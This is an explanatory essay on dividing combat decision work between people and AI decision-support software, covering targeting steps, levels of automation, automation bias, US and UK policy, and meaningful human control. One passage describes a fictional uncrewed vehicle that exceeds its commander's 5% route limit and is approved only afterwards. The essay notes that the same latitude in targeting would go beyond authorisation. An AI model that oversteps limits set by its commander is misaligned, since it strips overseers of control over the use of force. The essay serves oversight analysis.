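# Who Decides What: Dividing Roles Between Humans and AI Decision Support in Combat

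## How AI supports combat decisions, and what there is to divide

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and offers information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank possible targets, draft plans and estimate how many civilians a strike might harm. A person still makes the formal decision, but a lot of work comes before it, and someone has to decide whether a person, the software or both will do each part. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this role allocation.

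*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when the software relied on complex decision trees. Developers now train much of it on large volumes of data instead. This training lets the software handle video, speech and free text, but it also means that users often cannot tell how the software arrived at an output.

### What the software does

AI decision support builds on data fusion, in which software takes in reports from satellites, radar, drones, intercepted radio and social media, matches those that concern the same object, and puts the result on one map. Some of the input comes from object detection, in which a computer-vision model scans images and marks what it classifies as a tank, a launcher or a person, usually with a score. Other tools do one narrow job. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the company Primer that, by the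 company's account, picks Russian speech out of radio traffic, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. Its errors are likely to differ from those of a face-recognition system. For example, a harmless local expression could trigger an alert if the training data included too little of the dialect.

Target nomination goes further, with the software proposing a particular person, building or vehicle as a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of a list that includes people because their recorded habits correlate with those of existing suspects. Course-of-action generation produces options for what to do next, such as which unit moves where or which weapon suits which target.

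Language-model assistants add a chat interface to these systems, so an officer can type a question and get a summary, a draft report or a set of plans. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed a sample of largely American products and found some early demonstrations of an all-purpose assistant, or "battle buddy", that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that without clear limits, operators will use such a tool for tasks well beyond those its developers have tested.

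Blanchard and Bruun sort the outputs of all these systems by whether they describe, predict or recommend, a difference that affects how much the user is left to judge. Probasco and colleagues show that wording can matter a great deal. A screen that reads "90% chance of an uprising" gives the user a forecast, while one that reports unrest in 90% of past cases with the same indicators leaves the user to judge whether the present case is similar. Recommendations leave even less room for the user's judgment than forecasts. Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) reports on a panel at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales observed that a detection in a satellite image passes through people who can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. Far fewer people are in a position to catch a mistake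 when the machine selects the action.

### How an AI-DSS differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. People still make decisions about such a weapon, but they make them in advance and in general terms, such as by setting the types of target, the area and the duration. The user of an AI-DSS, by contrast, decides about a particular target. Blanchard and Bruun point out that errors therefore cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by an AI-DSS causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

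Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as decision support or a weapon can depend on how a force configures and commands it. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the panel that Woodcock reports, instead classified software by whether it has the capacity to connect its data processing to the use of force, with or without a human in between. By her test, a Patriot would be a weapon in both modes. Some definitions of decision support also blur the boundary. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers software that helps to "act upon" information as well as to interpret it, and gives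 the US military's Maven Smart System as one example.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to the comfort many people take from the distinction. They argue that regulators have treated AI-DSS as benign aids because a person decides, while the tools are now also used to identify, select and nominate targets. Whether that objection holds depends on what the person does, which has to be examined task by task through a strike.

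### One strike, step by step

Militaries organise this work as a targeting cycle in which they find, check, approve, strike and assess targets. Blanchard and Bruun condense several national versions into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six phases, including a separate one for the commander's decision. For targets that appear at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out a quicker sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage. Individual units also adapt the process, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) invites them to do. In real operations, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

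In an invented case, a division is fighting near a small town. Over six nights, drones film vehicles arriving at a farm depot on the outskirts, and direction-finding equipment locates a radio transmitter within 200 metres of the depot.

To flag the depot, the software matches the vehicles to the radio signal, compares the pattern with earlier enemy command posts, assigns a score of 0.87 and ranks the depot fourth on a list of sixty candidates. A machine could do all of this without help, but people chose beforehand which past cases to use as examples and what score puts a building on the list. They also decide how far down the list the staff will read. No one reviews a building that scores just below the threshold, so setting the threshold is a decision about targets, even though nobody considered that building individually.

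**An analyst checks it.** The analyst has to confirm that the software labelled the depot correctly and that the depot is not protected. A machine could fetch the footage, look for contrary evidence and compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, a register of protected sites. The list takes some interpretation. Germany entered a reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that some sites are listed for policy reasons, so not every attack on a listed site would break the law. A match does not show which kind of site the depot is unless someone recorded the reason for listing it.

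The analyst's remaining task is to ask whether the evidence supports the label. For example, farmers may be moving grain at night because it is harvest time. An analyst may notice grain trailers in the raw footage, but the software's summary alone provides no independent evidence for checking its conclusion. Software could also help question conclusions. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a US research programme that aims to evaluate and challenge those of intelligence analysts.

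**A lawyer and a planner estimate civilian harm.** The planner compares weapons and times of day. A machine could model the blast, estimate from phone data how many people are nearby, and report two expected civilian casualties at three in the morning and eleven at noon. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect better mapping of critical infrastructure to improve such estimates and so spare civilians. The lawyer must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, in which case international humanitarian law forbids the attack. A casualty estimate alone can't settle that. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the panel in The Hague that an algorithm's output is only ever a "technical proxy" in support of a legal judgement. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in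 the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that over-reliance on computational models can crowd out the contextual reasoning that proportionality calls for. In the invented case, the lawyer and planner would then discuss whether two casualties is a low number without discussing the military value of the command post.

**A commander approves.** The commander receives a single page on the depot, with a photograph, a label, a casualty estimate and a recommended weapon. A machine could have assembled the page, and after approval it could send the coordinates to a launcher and later compare images to assess the damage. The commander can approve, refuse, wait or send the page back with questions. This is formally the decision, but how much is left to decide depends on the three earlier steps.

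### Two ways to describe the division

Human-factors researchers have had a vocabulary for this since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full:

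| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
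| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list is a rule for automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. But it came with the caveat that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". At least two entries in the left-hand column now describe work that the software does in the invented strike. Object detection is the perception of patterns, and inferring a command post from earlier command posts is induction. Judgement remains a human task, but the list doesn't show which decisions require it. In the strike, these include setting the threshold for the target list and deciding that a grain trailer is only a grain trailer.

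Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose criticism de Winter and Dodou discuss, made a deeper objection. They rejected the whole exercise as resting on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unforeseen ones. De Winter and Dodou answer that the alternatives, which emphasize teamwork and complementarity, don't explicitly settle whether to automate a given function. Both points apply to the analyst. Someone who used to search footage and now confirms alerts has a new job and can make new kinds of mistakes, and the headquarters must still decide whether a person or the AI does the searching.

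Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, accept that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They proposed a finer description. Any task that a person and a machine share breaks down into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each can have its own level of automation, from low to high. For choosing and acting, they use a ten-point scale:

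1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
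10. It acts and disregards the person altogether.

Designers choose a level of automation by first considering its effects on the human: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Debates about military AI mostly use a coarser vocabulary. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop can supervise the action and stop it, and a human *out of* the loop has no part in the action once it starts. On the ten-point scale, "in the loop" covers levels 1 to 5 and "on the loop" corresponds roughly to level 6. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts before anyone hears of it. The loop terms describe the point where a choice becomes an action and do not cover acquiring or analysing information.

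Here is the depot again, under two divisions of the work.

| Function | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Staff decide where the drones look and can view all the footage | Software steers the drones and discards footage below a threshold |
| Analysing it | Software marks vehicles; the analyst works out what the building is | Software combines the evidence and labels the building a command post |
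| Choosing | Software lists the possible targets and weapons; staff weigh them (level 2) | Software puts forward one target, one weapon and one time (level 4) |
| Acting | An officer passes the order to the artillery (level 1) | The commander's click sends the coordinates to the launcher (level 5) |

An army could truthfully say that both strikes had a human in the loop. In strike A, people have handled the evidence at every stage, so a wrong identification would be largely their own mistake. In strike B, the error may arise during analysis and reach the commander as a plain fact about the building, and by then the footage that could correct it may be gone. Small design choices make a system more like A or more like B. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches human-machine teaming at the Dutch institute TNO, told the same panel that a system can display only the action with the highest probability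 or set out the pros and cons of several, and that the second display lets the user be more critical.

The four-function scheme has its own gaps. For example, it does not account for time. Klonowska remarked that a user with one hour for a decision will interact with the system quite differently from a user with five, but the table would be the same for both. In an exchange with fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scheme is best read as a record of how an organisation has assigned the work. It does not show whether the analyst in strike A really watches the footage, which depends largely on what the analyst believes about the software.

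### Beliefs about the system, and reliance on it

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, what the human does and how the two affect each other. It can be wrong about the machine. For example, the analyst may read the score of 0.87 as an 87% chance that the depot is a command post, when it measures only resemblance to past examples. A mental model can also be wrong about what other people are doing. Suppose the analyst passes doubtful cases along because the lawyer will look at them, the lawyer treats the identification as settled because the analyst has checked it, and the commander believes that both have independently reviewed the software's identification. Each of these beliefs is reasonable by itself, but the result is that nobody has verified the identification.

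Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, the analyst sees the grain trailers but approves the label because its score is high. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a clinic next door that is not in the database and that no one thought to look for. Checking the software's alerts more closely would not reveal the clinic, so the two errors need different remedies. Probasco and colleagues think untrained users are prone to assume the system is right even when they would judge otherwise, especially when the task is to integrate large amounts of data.

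Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. An officer who saw the software mistake a school bus for a troop carrier may ignore it from then on and go back to a manual search that misses more. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the situation at hand justifies. That reliability can change from place to place. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings from images of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The level of trust that was right in Houston could be too high there.

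No one can therefore judge calibration from an approval rate. Suppose the software nominates a hundred buildings and ninety of the nominations are correct. An analyst who approves all hundred lets ten errors through. An analyst who rejects ten at random, to avoid being a rubber stamp, will on average stop one error and discard nine correct nominations. The human check helps only if the rejections fall mostly on incorrect nominations, and an observer can't tell whether they do without knowing which nominations were incorrect.

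### Practitioners and governance researchers

Practitioners and governance researchers view the division of this work from very different vantage points. A practitioner is someone who commands, plans, analyses, advises on or operates in military operations, or is training to do so. The term covers everyone in the invented strike, including the lawyer, as well as a cadet who has never seen a targeting cell. A governance researcher studies or helps to shape rules for military AI, in a university, think tank, humanitarian body or campaign group. For example, Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy argue in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) that the way AI-DSS function challenges people's ability to exercise judgement. Much of this group's work centres on "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough understanding,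 time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it.

Some people are both practitioners and governance researchers. A military lawyer may clear strikes for several years and then write about the law of targeting at a university, and a serving officer may take a doctorate on autonomous weapons. Others fit neither label well. The panel in The Hague included an ICRC adviser and an academic lawyer alongside van Diggelen and Pavlin, who work on the technology itself and whose design choices settle part of the division of roles before any officer or lawyer sees it. Anyone comparing the two groups' beliefs has to decide where to put such people, and the size of the gap will depend partly on that decision.

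## Military policy and doctrine on the human role

Armed forces set out their own view of this division in weapons policy and command doctrine. These texts are evidence of what an institution wants its people to do and how it views the machine. The best known is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

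The directive's central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Tan describes the result as a risk calculation that considers what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage, where it will operate and how it might fail.

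The standard therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but it has firmer requirements for what the operator must be able to understand. The interface has to show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements come close to a rule about operators' mental models. The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and jamming.

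Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. These weapons may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over target selection.

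Whether the directive covers decision support depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. A tank's fire-control system that highlights vehicles for the gunner is part of one, so it is subject to the design rule but not the senior review. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The software that ranked the depot in the invented strike runs in a headquarters and fires nothing, so on the natural reading the directive does not cover it. That reading is open to dispute because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Defense Department dictionary, and because in strike B the commander's click sent the coordinates straight to a launcher.

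Even where the directive applies, much depends on what "select" means. In strike B, the software proposed a single building and the commander accepted it, which counts as selecting the target under the directive's terms. The directive doesn't specify how many alternatives the commander must see or whether anyone must look at the footage, although the interface is supposed to support "informed and appropriate decisions".

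Tan finds a related gap in the rule on groups of targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The rule does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible for what they hit. Tan is also unsure how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander and then carry out several of the steps themselves.

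### US policy in 2026

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March.

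President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. One stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Both provisions treat AI as part of the hierarchy, with the officers who use it accountable for it.

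A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision and asked how the department would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the directive at the centre of a fierce argument in Washington over whether the guardrails for AI-assisted bombing are adequate. The 2023 text was still in force on 24 July, when Tan described the update as pending. The deadline for replacing it fell in early September, and a new version could change any of its provisions.

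Targeting doctrine matters more than weapons policy for software like the depot tool. The Pentagon has revised that doctrine to give AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a news item that relays a Bloomberg report. Because the account is second-hand and the outlet receives Russian state funding, it is weak evidence of what the doctrine now requires of an analyst.

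### The Political Declaration and British policy

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states commit to training the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits, can make judgments in context and are less prone to automation bias. Because this provision relies on training users, a state could satisfy it with a course for analysts without changing the one-target screen or the five-minute deadline.

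The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets another flexible standard, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts either real-time supervision or setting operational limits beforehand, so a person can meet the standard without ever seeing the attack. The paper's general principles apply to all defence AI and call for clear human responsibility and defined means of control throughout a system's life. These principles therefore cover a British AI-DSS, but the weapons standard does not clearly apply to it.

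### Command, control and delegation

Officers interpret these phrases through a long-standing understanding of how one person can be responsible for work that others do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes this understanding, drawing on Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and the commander's role is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinate organisations carry out orders.

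Most Western armies say they practise mission command, which grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They may depart from the plan when circumstances change, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. The commander remains accountable for the outcome. Commanders also rely on staff officers for estimates they have no time to redo. If an AI-DSS counts as another member of the staff, accepting its ranking of targets resembles accepting an intelligence officer's, and the commander is equally accountable in both cases.

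Hepworth and colleagues check the principles of mission command against machines, relying largely on an earlier assessment by a researcher named Bunker.

| Principle | What it means between people | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Each side has confidence in the other, built on shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Commander and subordinates see the problem, the purpose and the risks alike | In some contexts |
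| Commander's intent | A concise statement of purpose, method and end state | In some contexts |
| Mission orders | The order fixes the result and leaves the method open | In some contexts |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act independently within the intent | In some contexts |
| Risk acceptance | People act decisively under a risk that the commander has accepted | Yes |

The principle that lets a commander stop checking is the only one here that fails outright. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can still have *confidence* in a machine that behaves predictably, and that this is enough for them to work together.

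### Meaningful human command

On that basis, they propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that control, where a person watches a system and can intervene at any moment, assumes a micromanaging operator and a machine with little autonomy. It also needs a communications link that an enemy will try to jam, and it loses the speed that made the machine attractive. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the intent and limits, and the machine works freely within them. Accountability then rests more on the team and its rules, at the level of the military unit, and less on one operator's power to override.

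The paper illustrates this with a fictional battlefield evacuation. A commander assigns an uncrewed ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers one route that is fast but exposed, one that is partly covered, and one that is well hidden but slow. The commander picks the second and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's report fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

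In the planning stage, the vehicle is a decision-support system, and a good one by the standards discussed earlier. It shows several options with their drawbacks, and the commander questions the trade-offs before choosing. After that, it is closer to an autonomous system. Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human team, but the machine also passed a limit and received approval afterwards. The detour is easy to accept in this story because the aim was to save a life and the choice was right. If the machine's task had been to find targets, the same latitude would have let it go beyond what a commander had authorised, based on its own interpretation of what the commander wanted.

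### Checkpoints

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), from the US National Defense University, keeps more of the human role at the moment of action. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the AI gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides directly. At the second, the AI ranks options and shapes courses of action. The person is still the main authority, but the AI has begun to frame the problem before deliberation starts. At the third, it carries out constrained tasks under supervision. At the fourth, it selects and acts within a defined mission. At the fifth, it directs itself across complex environments, and people handle only design, authorisation and strategic oversight. Most AI-DSS belong to the first two levels. Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people engage less, and that more autonomy alone does not increase it.

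Their remedy, "synthesized command and control", adjusts the level of autonomy to the mission. It includes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses an escalation threshold, transparent outputs, and auditable decision logs. An earlier essay, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), treats the human's position as something a commander can change during a conflict. A person may be in the loop when a decision commits the force, on the loop when tempo matters, or "near" the loop, shaping the framing, thresholds and intent throughout.

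The idea of a person near the loop fits the depot well, because the score that put it on the list was a threshold of this kind. The checkpoints fit less well, because reviewers at a later checkpoint cannot restore a building the software never listed. Annett and Giordano observe that early systems for intelligence and surveillance narrow the options people perceive before any human review begins. An audit log could at least reveal the omission afterwards, if it recorded what the system discarded as well as what it proposed.

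### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a management professor, goes furthest in moving the human role to decisions made before combat, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers spot one that may carry explosives or a family. Any rule for acting trades missed threats against civilian deaths, and none eliminates both. Santoro argues that the armed forces should set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because a tired soldier with seconds to decide cannot set it consistently. If the soldier relies on cues such as the van's movements and timing, a model could in principle use them too.

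In response to the objection that combat is too varied for any model to have learned, Santoro argues that a situation strange enough to defeat a model trained on extensive data will probably defeat a stressed operator as well. People in the field would therefore watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as patterns of engagement that drift from what the designers expected, instead of vetting individual decisions under fire. Santoro regards this as compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify the stage at which humans must exercise judgment. Santoro thinks the Pentagon has in practice defaulted to a human override at the last moment, when the case for one is weakest.

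Santoro's argument against relying on a last-moment veto is persuasive. A commander who gets one page on the depot knows less than the software does, so a veto at that point adds little. But the argument concerns operators who have "no more information than the system itself possesses", and an analyst with the raw footage may still spot the grain trailers. Designers also cannot fix the whole balance between civilian harm and military value in advance, because the harm that the law tolerates depends on the target's military value on the day. Monitoring for drift works only if someone finds out which strikes were mistaken, and after a strike on a distant building that can take months, if it happens at all.

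### How far a tool resembles a subordinate

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College rejects comparing an AI model to a staff officer. The comparison naturally leads people to worry about whether the model's estimate is accurate. That concern suits what Pfaff, following the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, calls puzzles, which have a right answer. Whether a depot is a command post is a puzzle, and someone who finds that the software got it wrong can retrain it. What the enemy will do after losing the depot is a mystery, which has no right answer to check against. A plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed despite relying on a spurious correlation.

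For mysteries, Pfaff would judge the whole system of people, software and procedures by its "cognitive fit" with the surroundings, meaning whether it presents the relevant facts intelligibly, produces plausible explanations that can guide action, and revises them in response to feedback. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention, which an accuracy score alone would not reveal.

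The proposal calls for commanders to assess fit in each decision cycle and track how it changes, but it is less clear about how to measure fit. If the outcome of one plan reveals little about whether the plan was sound, it also reveals little about fit. A staff might see a pattern over fifty decisions of the same kind, but conditions in a war rarely stay the same for that long.

The comparison with a subordinate also has problems in ordinary command. A commander can question an intelligence officer, who may admit to having guessed. A language model will answer questions too, but its explanation, however fluent, may not describe how it produced the recommendation. In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander. This confirms that it registered the words, but gives the commander little evidence of how it will weigh them when a tree blocks the road.

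Training an AI system also differs from training a subordinate. A captain who corrects a lieutenant can see whether the lieutenant has learned. Most units can't retrain their software, so the correction goes to a developer, and an update may alter behaviour that the staff had learned to expect. The U.S. Department of Defense recognises this for autonomous weapons, where a substantial change to the algorithms can trigger a new senior review. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train alongside machines to learn the machines' limits, and they warn that people may invent explanations for a machine's behaviour. In their hypothetical example, a supply vehicle always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how the algorithm weighs familiar data, and the soldiers come to treat it like a military working dog.

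A machine cannot be punished. Santoro would divide responsibility among the people involved, including engineers, according to their degree of fault, as military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intent. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed the rules. This is sensible, but many of those engineers work for private companies, and commanders cannot discipline them as subordinates. The June memorandum keeps accountability inside the chain of command, so in the depot case the commander answers for a threshold that someone else chose, perhaps years earlier.

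### What the United Nations talks have settled

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and an expert group took up the subject after 2016. Tan notes that the UN's New Agenda for Peace, issued a decade into the talks, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and that states missed this goal partly because they disagree about what such a weapon is. China backed a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues consider the criteria it used to define the weapons technologically and logically implausible. One criterion in China's position paper that year was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a military could support the ban and give up very little. The paper states a diplomatic position and is weak evidence of how Chinese commanders divide work between humans and machines.

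The expert group has also changed its wording on the human role, from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new phrase combines the British term "context-appropriate" with the American term "judgement". Tan reports that the group was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons.

The talks on autonomous weapons have produced a phrase and draft text. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems whose recommendations a person must approve, however brief the approval. Rules on what counts as human judgement could still influence how armies treat decision support, but no state would have to apply them to it.

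### Rules and practice

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the rules are applied, even to weapons they plainly cover. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposal had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the review, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still saying little about its reviews in October 2023. A legislative provision in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection would require the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons.

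Software in a headquarters needs no senior review under the directive, so it leaves no record of one. Policy documents also can't show how people use their tools. Even if an army trains its analysts against automation bias and gives them an interface that sets out the evidence, an analyst at the end of a long shift may still approve every alert without opening the footage.

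## Governance research on what the human must be able to do

An analyst who approves every alert without opening the footage still satisfies a rule that a human must decide. Governance researchers have spent more than a decade trying to define what is missing in such cases. Their best-known answer is meaningful human control, which campaigners first demanded for weapons and which later became a standard for decision support.

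### A demand about individual attacks

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a government promise that weapons would always remain under human control. Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2011 was less firm. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the strength of its own sensors. Article 36 asked the government to spell out what control meant and proposed three minimum requirements:

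- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the aims and the weapon's effects, and know why a specific object came up as a target.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The first requirement already reaches software in a headquarters. Asking why the depot came up as a target means asking what produced its score of 0.87. Article 36 (2016) later made the point more sharply. One of its two premises was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control anything in a substantive sense. (The other was that most people find a machine using force with no human control at all unacceptable.)

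Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. The phrase then came into wide use before its meaning was settled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without them, it is unclear whether a person must control the weapon, some of its functions or each use of it. A ministry could say it controlled the depot software because it had tested and approved the product, even if nobody had examined the farm closely.

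When critics called the term "meaningful human control" vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague, and that "meaningful" only marks a threshold for states to negotiate. That reply is fair, but it gives engineers very little guidance on what to build.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia does not meet the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people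 act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

The first, **tracking**, requires the whole system, including its operators and screens, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses some method to learn whether children are at a target. The method tracks their presence if it would report them when present and would not report them when absent. One correct report is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

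The second is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how these two kinds of understanding can instead be split between people, with programmers knowing a machine's limits but assuming that the military will make the moral decisions, and commanders accepting responsibility but overestimating the machine.

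In the depot strike, the commander's reason for attacking is to destroy a command post, which would not justify attacking a farm. The software responds to vehicles at night and a transmitter nearby. If the building were a grain store at harvest time, with a farmer's radio in the yard, the software might still score it 0.87. If so, the software does not track the commander's reason, even if the depot really is a command post. In strike A, the analyst can see grain trailers in the footage, so the analyst and the software together may pass the test. In strike B, the software has discarded footage and assigned the label, so little that happens afterwards can respond to the difference between a grain store and a command post.

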